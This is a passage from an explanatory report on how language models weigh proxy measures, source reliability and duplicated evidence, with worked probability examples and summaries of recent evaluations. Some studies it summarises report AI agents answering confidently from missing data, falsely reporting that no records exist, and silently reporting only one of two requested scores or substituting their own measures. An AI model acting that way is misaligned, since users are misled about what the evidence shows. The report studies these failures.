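*Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* (Jiang, Wang and Wu, 2026) found that model-made measures did better, at least for some questions. The researchers had a model estimate computer use, foreign-language use, weekly hours and management duties at work for 6,896 workers in a Chinese household survey, based on other information about each worker. They then compared the estimates with the workers' own answers.

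The results for computer use, which come from the more detailed of two prompts, depend heavily on the question. The last two columns use the 1 − r² formula.

| Comparison | Correlation | Variance left | Sd left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of different occupations | 0.90 | 20% | 44% |
| All individuals | 0.63 | 61% | 78% |
| Individuals within an occupation | 0.30 | 91% | 95% |

The same estimates would be good evidence that accountants use computers more than cooks do, but very poor evidence of which of two accountants uses them more. When the model had only a person's occupation and basic demographics, the average within-occupation correlation across all four facts fell from about 0.26 to 0.10.

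Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the model's estimates led to the same conclusions about job satisfaction as the survey answers did. The survey answers showed a statistically significant association in 30 comparisons. The estimates detected 18 of these and never gave a significant result in the opposite direction. Their associations were usually smaller than the survey's, with a median ratio of 0.61. A significant association in the estimates was therefore a good sign that the survey had one too, but the lack of one was much weaker evidence that the survey had none. These results come from a corrected version of the paper. In the first version, the model's input sometimes included answers closely related to the one it was estimating, which may have made its estimates look more accurate than they were.

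A rule such as "divide by 0.61" wouldn't work elsewhere. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) used simulated customers as a proxy for real ones in 67 past marketing experiments that each compared two versions. The simulations were about as accurate as uninformed guesses at predicting which version would do better, and they overstated the size of the effects.

Published research often gives readers little help in judging proxy measures. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) found 27 papers in eight leading journals that used language models to measure social concepts, in 50 tasks. The papers reported no validation for 8 tasks and only one kind for 28 others, most often a comparison with human labels or another reference measure. In 29 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase, such as "offensive", without defining it. A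 model summarizing one of these papers may be unable to tell how closely the measure matches the concept, so its confidence should be lower.

### Do summaries replace the target with the proxy?

If a report shows that a drug suppresses extra heartbeats, a model could write "the drug works" without mentioning that the evidence concerns heartbeats. No published study seems to have tested directly how often models do this. Related studies give reasons to expect it, but no rate.

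Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, studied what AI agents do when they can't answer a question from their data. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene data and deleted the evidence that determined each answer. Claude agents, including some running Opus 5.5, reported in only 35% of runs that the question could not be answered from the data. In 84% of those runs, they still gave the original answer. One agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data and chose it anyway, calling it "the only option left".

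The format partly explains this result, because the agents had to pick an answer. When Zhang and Li let them answer that the data were insufficient, the score for sticking with the original answer fell by more than half. Someone writing a summary can always say that the data are insufficient, but a request for a one-line answer puts similar pressure on a model. These agents also often recognized the gap without letting it change their answer.

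Database searches offer a closer parallel. "No records matched" is a proxy for "no such records exist", and it fails when the search uses the wrong label. In *SilentProbe* (2026), agents searched for "information security", then "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", and found nothing because the database's label was "it". Of the failed searches, 41% led to a false report that nothing existed, and 28% led to such a report with no hedge. Most answers included some hedge.

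AI systems that run whole research projects sometimes change what they measure. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) asked such systems to evaluate a method using two accuracy scores. In one setup, all ten runs of one system, Agent Laboratory, reported only the score listed first in the prompt. Another system, The AI Scientist v2, sometimes substituted its own measures.

A source may also have replaced the target before the model reads it. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites an analysis of clinical trials whose main result was not statistically significant. About 60% of the abstracts contained spin, meaning wording that makes a treatment look better than the main result justifies, for example by stressing a secondary outcome. A model that reads only such an abstract can repeat the replacement, and it may also broaden the claim, as *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model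 Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found summaries often do.

It wouldn't be hard for researchers to test this directly. They could give a model surrogate results from trials that later measured deaths, ask whether each treatment saves lives, and count how often the model's headline gives an answer without mentioning the surrogate. The later results would also show how much confidence those headlines deserved. The trials would need to be obscure, because the model's training data might include the outcomes of famous cases like the heart drugs.

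## Source quality: models that recognize weak evidence but do not discount it

A source can report recently and directly on the target and still be wrong. How far its report should move a reader depends on how often the source is right. If it is right with the same probability r whichever answer is true, then

new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a factory has closed. If a source then reports that it has, she should raise her estimate to 65% if the source is right 65% of the time, and to 95% if it is right 95% of the time. If she had started at 20%, the less reliable source's report should have raised her estimate to 32%, and the more reliable source's report to 83%.

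The condition "whichever answer is true" matters because a newsletter that prints every rumored closure as fact will be right 65% of the time if 65% of the rumors are true, even though its reports give no evidence about which rumors are true.

When the input is a quantity, a weaker source gets a larger standard deviation (sd). In the flu example, each news report has an sd of 20, so it already counts for less than a fresh official count with an sd of 5 would.

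A model can be calibrated without discounting weak evidence, like the forecaster who said "30%" every time. If half the claims it reads come from the source that is right 65% of the time and half from the one that is right 95% of the time, it can give every claim 80% confidence and still be calibrated. But its Brier score is then 0.16, compared with about 0.14 if it matched its confidence to each source's accuracy, and its readers will trust the weak source too much and the strong one too little.

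### Identifying the better source and acting on it

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models that can tell a good source from a poor one also let the difference affect their answers. They wrote 500 scenarios about small factual questions, such as whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. In the main test, two sources disagreed. One had been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped only the two records and measured how often the model's choice followed the better one.

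By the coin formula, the first source should be right about 80% of the time and the second about 50%. The second source's report therefore gives the model no information, and the model should accept the first source's report unless it has other evidence.

The table shows results for 7 of the 13 models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios. The last two columns give the change in each model's choices, in percentage points.

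| Model | Identified the better source | Records swapped | Order of reports reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |

All seven models could identify which source had the better record. GPT-6 Sol then favored that source every time, and Kimi-K2.6 and Grok 4.3 usually did. Qwen3.8-27B gave the same answer before and after the swap in every scenario.

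Zhang and colleagues don't mark any of these choices as right or wrong. Each scenario also contained a trusted record from two hours before the reported event, so a model that was very sure nothing had changed since then could reasonably ignore both sources. That reasoning doesn't justify the answers of Qwen3.5-27B, which ignored the records but often changed its answer when the reports switched order in the prompt.

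GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether two reports had separate origins, which is a different part of judging evidence, so its low score doesn't mean that it ignored evidence in general. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Qwen models, because they had to answer without reasoning first, while the other models in the table ran under their providers' own settings.

A model could score perfectly on this test and still sound equally sure whether a source is right 65% or 95% of the time. The models only had to pick one answer, and following either source beats a coin flip. Stating the right confidence requires the numbers in the record as well as the ranking, and some models had trouble recovering those numbers. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B ranked the two sources correctly about 99% of the time but recovered both counts in only 55% and 59% of cases, respectively. GPT-6 Sol got nearly every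 count right.

### What a clearer record and a stated rule can do

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models use the records. Just before the question, they added one of three passages: the relevant facts restated in prose, the same facts in a structured record, or the structured record followed by a rule for weighing evidence. The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence, whether reports shared an origin, and when events happened. It didn't favor either answer.

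The table shows how many percentage points the models' choices changed when the records were swapped, this time across all 500 scenarios.

| Model | Original prompt | Facts restated | Structured record | Record and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, and the rule helped them much more. Arranging the facts as a structured record made no clear difference compared with simply restating them. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect, so the models weren't just responding to a longer prompt.

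With the rule, Qwen3.5-27B's response to the time of events fell by 12 points. Nothing made the smallest model use the records, although the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins. Because the effects differ between models, people who write such a rule need to test it on the model that will follow it.

### Judging a source from its name

Most documents don't come with a list of their source's past successes and failures. The model is given the name of a newspaper or website and has to rely on what it learned about that source in training.

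Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this in nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Haiti in 1984. They then told it that a named news source had given a different figure, and asked again. The source's figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sources varied in popularity and in how reliable existing rating systems judged them to be.

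The models barely distinguished between reliable and unreliable sources. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a source's reliability and how much the model changed its answer ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. Over all models, a source's popularity correlated slightly more strongly with the change (0.07) than its reliability did (0.03).

Those correlations understate how well the models did, because the size of a change depends mainly on the question. A model that revises a population figure will move by more than one that revises a percentage, however reliable it rates the source. A fairer test compares two trials with the same question and the same false figure but different sources. The more reliable source should produce the larger change, and it did so 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. This measure is also limited, because the models kept their original answer in about 48%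 of trials, leaving no change for source quality to affect. Some of that was reasonable, since a model that already has the right answer should keep it, whichever newspaper contradicts it.

Larger and newer models got better at rejecting false figures but not at weighing sources. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when it saw a wrong figure, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But its correlation with source reliability was only 0.03. It could apparently judge many claims on their content, which doesn't help when it has no independent knowledge of the subject.

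When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each source before revising their answers, the models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with outside ratings. The size of the models' revisions correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the outside ratings. So the models misjudged sources and also applied their own judgments loosely. It is hard to say how loosely, because differences between questions also lower the 0.46, and because a model that found a figure implausible may have rated its source lower for that reason.

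GPT-5 did badly here, and GPT-6 Sol did perfectly in the cabinet scenarios. But GPT-6 Sol also had an easier task, because the prompt included each source's record. Giving a model a source's record is probably safer than giving it only the source's name, at least for models that have shown they can use such records.

### Hearsay and lucky guesses

Models do respond to cruder signs of reliability. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models an everyday conclusion and then a new sentence that made it more or less likely. For example, someone who sees wet ground and umbrellas might conclude that it has rained, and then hear about a water festival nearby. The prompt introduced the new sentence as something "you learned" or something "someone said". The 15 setups included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, some at more than one setting.

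On average, the models' probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points, depending on the setup. In 13 of the 15 setups, the "someone said" wording reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points. We can't tell whether that discount was the right size, because the dataset records only which way each sentence should move belief, and Jhang makes no claim about this.

In seven of the setups, however, the hearsay wording also made models more likely to move in the wrong direction. Doubt about a speaker should shrink the effect of a statement without reversing it, unless the speaker is wrong more often than right. Part of the smaller average movement therefore comes from errors rather than sensible discounting.

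An older test, *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), measured stated confidence more directly. It gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o science questions with evidence of varying strength. Both models stated higher confidence when the answer came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post. But when an explanation reached the right answer through guesswork or a vague memory, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73% to 88% while its stated confidence fell from about 93% to 90%.

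GPT-4o used the guess without becoming more confident, which improved its calibration because every guess in the test was correct. Wrong guesses would lower its accuracy and leave its confidence high. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on arithmetic problems, where false explanations raised its stated confidence from 74% to 93% and its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

### Medical studies with weak designs

In medicine, the quality of a source depends largely on how researchers ran the study. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, in which experts gather the studies on a treatment and judge how far to trust them. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) took 284 conclusions from 100 of these reviews and gave 24 models the same studies. They asked the models whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome, whether its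 effect was uncertain, or whether the data were insufficient.

The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the experts 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 60% of the time. Models did worst when the experts had called an effect uncertain, often giving a more definite answer. They were also less accurate when the experts rated the evidence lower, which is when readers most need a warning. Additional training on medical text didn't help.

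Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lacked skepticism about poor studies. DeepSeek V3 matched 92% of the reviews' conclusions when every study agreed with the review, but only 41% when none did. That comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also classified which way each study pointed. It was bound to match the review more often when it read every study as agreeing with the review.

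The models also had only the abstract for about two thirds of the 329 articles. An abstract may not mention that patients knew which treatment they were getting or that many dropped out, so missing information could explain some of the models' failure to discount weak evidence. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because a longer prompt that told models to summarize each study's design and grade its evidence didn't remove the pattern.

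These were the leading models of May 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger in general. They may not be better at discounting weak evidence, though, since Qwen3.8-27B ignored the sources' records in the cabinet scenarios as completely as its predecessors did.

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 of the same questions and replaced the treatment in each question and its studies with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. They kept the trial results the same, so a model might read that patients given mustard gas had recovered faster.

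A sensible reader would conclude that something was wrong with the studies. Someone who gives a toxic dose a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping should raise that chance only to about 0.2% after a trial that is right 95% of the time reports a benefit. The nine models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave much the same answers as they had for the real treatments. Without the studies, they chose "uncertain" more often, so they could to some extent recognize that the treatments were implausible.

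A prompt that encouraged skepticism helped a little, but under that prompt, swapping in a counterfactual treatment still raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. Some models identified the problem but explained it away. For example, one suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat, possibly absorbable surgical material.

The questions were about what the given studies showed, so a model could answer "higher" without believing it. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually stick to the documents they receive. A model can write a headline that follows the documents and is still honest, such as "The trials report faster recovery, but the treatment they name is a poison, so the documents are probably corrupt." The models rarely expressed such doubt.

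### Adopting answers already judged invalid

A model might fail to discount a bad claim because it can't tell that the claim is bad, or because it can tell but doesn't act on it. To separate these causes, Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave 12 open models the same problems in three forms. The model had to solve the problem alone, judge whether a proposed answer was valid, or solve the problem after a user or a software tool had suggested that answer.

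The clearest results come from logic puzzles in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. These puzzles are hard to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the list. When the models could write out their reasoning, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions. When given the same solutions as suggestions, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every invalid solution, adopted all of them.

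The rejection rates alone could overstate the models' ability, because that check included no valid solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. But in another test on individual conditions, eleven models did better than chance at telling which conditions a solution satisfied.

Problems in physics and biology gave less extreme results. In the 18 combinations of model and task where the check was informative, models adopted 42% to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, and the rate was above 80% in 13 of the 18. Rejecting an answer made a measurable difference only when the task was to compare two strands of DNA letter by letter, which was also the easiest kind of task to check.

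The check and the suggestion came in separate prompts, so these models weren't contradicting themselves within one response, and a model that adopted a bad answer may never have checked it. In the science tasks, ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens (words or parts of words) of working, although they could have used 4,096. Gemma-4-31B was the exception. It adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to answer at once, 45% in the third of cases where it wrote least, and 21% in the third where it wrote most.

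At least one small model had information about whether a suggested answer's last digit was right but didn't use it, so failing to check isn't the whole explanation. Kawada and Kellis looked inside Llama-3.1-8B while it did arithmetic and found a signal that distinguished suggested answers with the right last digit from those with the wrong one. Strengthening or weakening the signal hardly changed which answers the model gave. In Gemma-4-E4B the signal was harder to read, but strengthening it raised the share of suggestions the model accepted from 37% to 53%.

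The source a user gave for a suggestion did affect whether the models accepted it. In arithmetic problems, all nine models tested were more likely to accept a wrong answer from a user who said "my calculator showed" it than from one who said "I believe" it, with a typical difference of 18 percentage points. It is reasonable to trust a calculator more than a belief, but a user can claim to have used a calculator without having done so.

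### Asking a model to check its sources

Adding "check your sources" to the prompt may not be enough to stop a model from relying on weak ones, and the puzzle results show why. The model can judge a source correctly and still leave the headline unchanged, just as Llama-3.1-8B labeled outdated medical documents as superseded and then followed them.

The timing of the check matters too. Kawada and Kellis asked Llama-3.1-8B whether a suggested wrong answer was correct, both before and after it solved the problem. It called the suggestion correct in 58 of 60 cases beforehand but in only 29 afterwards, close to the 28 in which it had adopted the suggestion. When the researchers altered the model's internal state so that it never adopted the suggestion, it called all 60 suggestions incorrect. The later verdict tracked the model's own answer, so it couldn't serve as a check on that answer.

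A model is also worst at checking a source that makes the same mistakes it does. In arithmetic, Gemma-4-31B accepted 6% of ordinary wrong answers but 65% of suggestions that matched its own most common wrong answer. A model that reviews a page written by a similar model may therefore accept the errors they share.

A better prompt would have the model check source quality before it answers, give it room to reason, and specify what the result of the check should change. The weighting rule specified what should change, and it raised the two larger Qwen models' use of source records by 39 and 47 percentage points. Prompts that only called for skepticism or a grade did much less in the medical tests. Models such as GPT-6 Sol may not need the rule when they have the source record, but their stated percentages may not be as good as their choices.

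Software can also apply the discount. The model gives its probability before it reads the report, someone supplies the source's track record, and the program applies the odds formula. If the model starts at 40% and the source is right 65% of the time, a report in favor raises the estimate to 55%, however persuasive the report is.

As with the economic forecasters, a newspaper's track record has to come from comparable cases, and a model's own rating of the newspaper is a poor substitute. If the newspaper's reliability on hospital admissions could be between 55% and 85%, the same report could put the estimate between 45% and 79%, and the summary should make clear that the estimate depends on how far the reader trusts the newspaper.

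## Combining inputs without counting the same evidence twice

Once each input has a realistic standard deviation, the model must combine them into one estimate. In the flu example, the inputs are a count of 90, an index reading of 120 and two news reports of 130. A plain average would ignore differences in reliability and count the hospital's statement twice.

### Weighting inputs by precision

Suppose two unbiased estimates of the same quantity, x₁ and x₂, have independent errors with variances v₁ and v₂. If x₁ gets a weight of w and x₂ gets the remaining 1 − w, the combined estimate has a variance of

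w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂

This is smallest where its slope, 2wv₁ − 2(1 − w)v₂, equals zero, so w = v₂/(v₁ + v₂). Each estimate's weight should therefore be proportional to 1 divided by its variance, which statisticians call its precision. Putting that w back into the formula shows that precisions add up. For any number of independent inputs,

combined precision = sum of (1/vᵢ)

combined estimate = sum of (xᵢ/vᵢ) ÷ combined precision

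Two independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 20, combine into one with a standard deviation of about 14. This is inverse-variance weighting, which Cochrane teaches for pooling medical trials. Each independent input makes the estimate more precise, whereas a conclusion that depends on several premises all being true becomes less likely with each one added.

Turning the result into a probability also requires assuming that errors follow a bell curve and that every level of admissions was equally plausible before anyone read the documents (a flat prior). An officer who knows the usual level for the time of year could add it as another input.

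### The flu example, solved three ways

Allowing for the count's age raised its variance from 25 to 525. Allowing for a possible change in the relation between sales and admissions raised the index's variance from 400 to 625. The hospital statement's variance stayed at 400.

| Method | Estimate | Sd | Chance above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected variances, both news reports counted | 95.8 | 4.6 | 18% |
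| Corrected variances, both news reports counted | 119.2 | 10.8 | 96% |
| Corrected variances, hospital statement counted once | 114.6 | 12.9 | 87% |

The last row comes from

precision = 1/525 + 1/625 + 1/400 = 0.006005

estimate = (90/525 + 120/625 + 130/400) ÷ 0.006005 = 114.6

The variance is 1/0.006005, or about 167, so the standard deviation is 12.9. The threshold of 100 is about 1.1 standard deviations below the estimate, which gives an 87% probability that the true value is above the threshold.

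With the uncorrected variances, the officer would read that admissions were probably below 100, when the evidence indicates they were probably above it. That version gives the five-week-old count 84% of the weight, compared with 32% in the last version. Poor handling of uncertainty can therefore reverse the main conclusion as well as exaggerate it.

Counting the hospital statement twice doesn't change the direction of the headline finding, but it overstates the confidence in it. The officer would think her chance of being wrong was 1 in 26 when it was about 1 in 8.

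Fixing only one of these faults can make the result worse. If the model counted the hospital statement once but kept the uncorrected variances, the chance of exceeding 100 would fall from 18% to 10%, further from the right answer, because the extra copy of the statement had partly offset the excess weight on the old count. A developer who removed duplicates and then checked only the headline figures might wrongly conclude that doing so was a mistake.

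### What related reports are worth

The two news reports are copies of one statement, so together they are worth one report. Other reports are related without being copies. Suppose k reports each have an error variance of v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their sum then contains k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of ρv, so their average has a variance of

[kv + k(k − 1)ρv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

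The average of n independent reports has a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the k related ones are worth:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Six reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 6/3.5, or about 1.7, independent ones. As the number of reports grows, the equivalent number of independent reports approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so no number of reports with a correlation of 0.5 is worth more than 2 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, described such upper limits as "remarkably low".

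When several reports rely on one document and each adds its own independent reading errors, ρ is the share of a report's error variance that comes from the document (Bara, 2026, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*). Suppose the flu reporters had each misheard the hospital slightly, so that their own errors accounted for 100 of each report's error variance of 400. Then ρ would be 0.75, the two reports would be worth 1.14 independent reports, and the chance of exceeding 100 would be 89%.

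Bara also measured the harm done by wrongly treating evidence as independent. A small Claude Haiku model read memos about fictional companies and used the figures in them to work out each company's quarterly revenue. The memos themselves were off by random amounts. The model read the same memo up to 32 times, and a program combined its answers into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time.

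When the program treated the readings as independent, its ranges contained the truth 94% of the time with one reading but only 26% with 32. Allowing for the fact that the readings came from the same memo kept the figure between 85% and 94%. The model also tended to misread a memo the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between its reading errors. A program that also allowed for these repeated errors produced ranges that contained the truth 94% to 95% of the time.

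The shared memo caused the problem, not the number of readings. When each of the 16 readings came from a different memo, the program that assumed independence was right 93% of the time, as often as the program that tracked each reading's source.

### Finding out whether reports share an origin

Suppose two reports agree, and each is right 70% of the time. If one copies the other, the chance that they are right is still 70%. If they are independent, the chance is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. Bara points out that the reports can look identical in both cases, so no rule based only on their text can always give the right answer. A compromise of 77% would be about 7 points off in either case.

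Similar wording is some evidence of a shared origin, and software often removes near-duplicates on that basis. Bara tested this with sets of four reports that came from either one memo or four, and varied the vocabulary of their explanations. Different vocabulary raised the number of sources the software detected by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the real number raised it by only 0.04. The explanations came from templates designed to make the task hard, so the test doesn't measure how often such software fails in practice. But it shows why software could count two newspapers' separate write-ups of one hospital statement as two sources.

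A record of where each report's evidence came from is more reliable, and researchers have begun to train models to use one. But reports with separate origins can still have related errors. If the official count and the hospital statement both relied on the same faulty flu test, their errors would be related even though neither copied the other.

### Inputs that disagree too much

Independent inputs should differ by about as much as expected from their errors. A system can check this by dividing each input's squared distance from the combined estimate by that input's variance, then adding up the results. If the variances are right, the expected total is one less than the number of inputs.

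In the flu example, using all four documents with uncorrected variances gives a total of 8.7, compared with an expected 3. Chance alone would produce a total at least that high about 3% of the time, which is a good reason to look for something missing from the variances. With both corrections and the hospital statement counted once, the total is 1.8, close to the expected 2.

This check is bad at catching double counting because copies always match. With corrected variances and both news reports included, the total is 2.2, below the expected 3, so nothing looks wrong.

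When inputs still disagree after someone has looked for a cause, medical statisticians often add a between-source variance, τ². Cochrane's *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan* models each study's result as the overall average, plus the study's own deviation from that average, with variance τ², plus random error, with variance s². Each study's weight becomes 1/(s² + τ²).

For example, suppose two surveys put weekly admissions in another city at 80 and 140, each with an sd of 10. Inverse-variance weighting gives 110 with an sd of 7, and a 92% chance that admissions exceed 100. But the surveys differ by 60, when their stated errors imply a typical gap of about 14. The variance between the two figures is 60²/2 = 1,800. The stated errors account for 100 of that, which leaves 1,700 as the extra variance between surveys, τ². Adding τ² to each survey's variance raises the combined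 sd to 30 and lowers the chance to 63%.

Two inputs are far too few to estimate τ² reliably, and Cochrane (2022) warns that the estimate may also be inaccurate when studies are biased. A large τ² also makes the weights more equal. An input with an sd of 5 normally gets 16 times the weight of one with an sd of 20, but less than twice the weight if τ² is 400. If the weak inputs are biased, the more equal weights give that bias more influence.

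A wider bell curve may also have the wrong shape. If one of the two surveys left out several hospitals and the other was sound, the true figure is probably near 140, not 110. When the model can't determine which survey is at fault, it should report both figures and the conflict between them.

### When nobody knows how inputs are related

Robots often merge position estimates that may share some sensor data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends a method called covariance intersection for this, because it doesn't understate the error of the result, however the inputs are related, as long as each input's own variance is right.

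The method gives each input a share, with the shares adding up to 1, and multiplies each precision by its share before adding. For two inputs,

combined precision = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂

where ω is the share of the first. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. If they were independent, combining them would cut the variance to a half. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1, so the second estimate adds no precision.

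Suppose the officer didn't know how the errors in the count, the index and the hospital statement were related. With equal shares, the estimate stays at 114.6, but the standard deviation rises from 12.9 to 22.4 and the chance of exceeding 100 falls from 87% to 74%.

Engineers often choose the shares that minimize the variance. For single numbers, this gives the whole share to the most precise input and ignores the others. In the flu example, only the hospital statement would remain, giving an estimate of 130 with an sd of 20 and a 93% chance of exceeding 100. The rule is designed to keep the standard deviation cautious, but here it would make the yes-or-no headline more confident because it would discard the only input below 100.

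The cautious rule loses less precision when some of the relations between errors are known. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) covers cases where only some of them are unknown. If the officer knew that the count and index were independent of the news but couldn't tell whether the two news reports were related, she could apply the cautious rule to those two reports alone. They would count as one report with an sd of 20, which would take her back to 87%.

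### Telling a model to count each source once

Developers who worry about double counting often just tell the model to count each source once. To test whether this helps, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali wrote 2,976 problems for which they could calculate the right probability exactly (*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, 2026).

Each problem had a hidden fact, either 0 or 1. Two sources each formed their own reading of it and issued three reports of that reading, some of them flipped at random. Any single report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between whether two reports from the same source were right. At a correlation of 0, the reports' errors were independent, and at 1, all three reports were always identical. The prompt gave all of these probabilities, so the models had enough information to calculate the answer.

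The table shows how much agreeing reports from one source are worth, in units of one independent report.

| Dependence | Second report adds | Third report adds | All three are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The formula for correlated reports gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle rows. It is exact for errors that follow a bell curve but approximate for yes/no reports.

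In one problem, the dependence was 0.3 and the two answers were equally likely at the start. One source's three reports were all 1, while the other source gave two 1s and a 0. The correct probability of 1 was 84%, and treating all six reports as independent would have given 92%. The instruction was for models to use only the earliest report from each source. Both were 1, which gives 78%. If the 0 had arrived first, the same instruction would have given 50%.

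Four models answered every problem with and without the instruction. Shao and colleagues scored them on the average squared gap between their answer and the right probability, which is also how far their expected Brier score was above the best possible. These are the results for the 744 problems with a dependence of 0:

| Model | Answers that matched the rule | Error without instruction | Error with instruction |
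|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | 0.079 | 0.065 |

Before the instruction, Opus and Sol were already giving almost exactly the right answer. The instruction replaced a correct calculation with one that discarded four of the six reports. Both models followed it perfectly, so their expected Brier score rose by about a third, from 0.133 to 0.177.

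Haiku gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every level of dependence. When the reports were independent, this caused less error than discarding most of them, so the instruction increased its error. When they were identical, Haiku treated three reports as worth 2.9 independent ones, and the instruction cut its error from 0.031 to 0.001. The instruction started to help somewhere between a dependence of 0.3 and 0.6.

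Luna, by contrast, often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability. The instruction made it do so less often, which reduced its error, but Luna matched the rule's answer in only one of the 415 independent-report problems where that answer differed from the starting probability. A developer who checked only whether models obeyed the instruction would have ranked Luna last, although it was the only one of the four that the instruction helped on these problems.

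Part of the loss came from keeping only each source's earliest report. At a dependence of 0, the loss was 0.045 under this rule and would have been 0.019 if each source had one vote, decided by the majority of its reports. Both rules are correct when the reports are exact copies.

Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which told the model that copies add nothing, that the value of other reports from one source depends on how they arose, and that it should neither overcount nor undercount them. The note never raised a model's average error by more than 0.0002 at any level of dependence. But with identical reports, it reduced Haiku's error by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict instruction.

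The near-perfect scores of Opus and Sol show that they can do the calculation when someone supplies the numbers, but real documents don't come with a stated correlation. In a follow-up, the prompt described the dependence only in words. Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when the prompt gave the numbers. Some misses were unavoidable because the exact answer depended on numbers the models no longer had.

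Haiku's exact answers also fell from 375 to 75 of 998 when the prompt included an instruction not to show its reasoning. Developers can check whether an instruction helps by comparing Brier scores with and without it on questions with known answers.

### Confidence from two models that debate

Double counting can also happen when one model checks another. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026), two models answered a question, read each other's reasoning and answered again. A model's new answer replaced its old one only if the model's confidence had risen by more than a set amount. A program then combined the two models' confidences into one.

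If the models agree, with confidences c₁ and c₂, and their evidence is independent, the combined confidence is

c₁c₂ / [c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)]

If two models agree and each is 80% confident, their combined confidence would be 94%, which amounts to adding their log-odds. If they disagree, the program picks the more confident answer and subtracts the other model's log-odds, so 80% against 60% gives 73%.

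The models are unlikely to have independent evidence, since they have read each other's arguments and probably trained on much of the same text. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount, which they fitted on questions with known answers. A discount of 1 means full independence. A discount of 0.5 would combine two confidences of 80% into 80%, as if the second model had added nothing.

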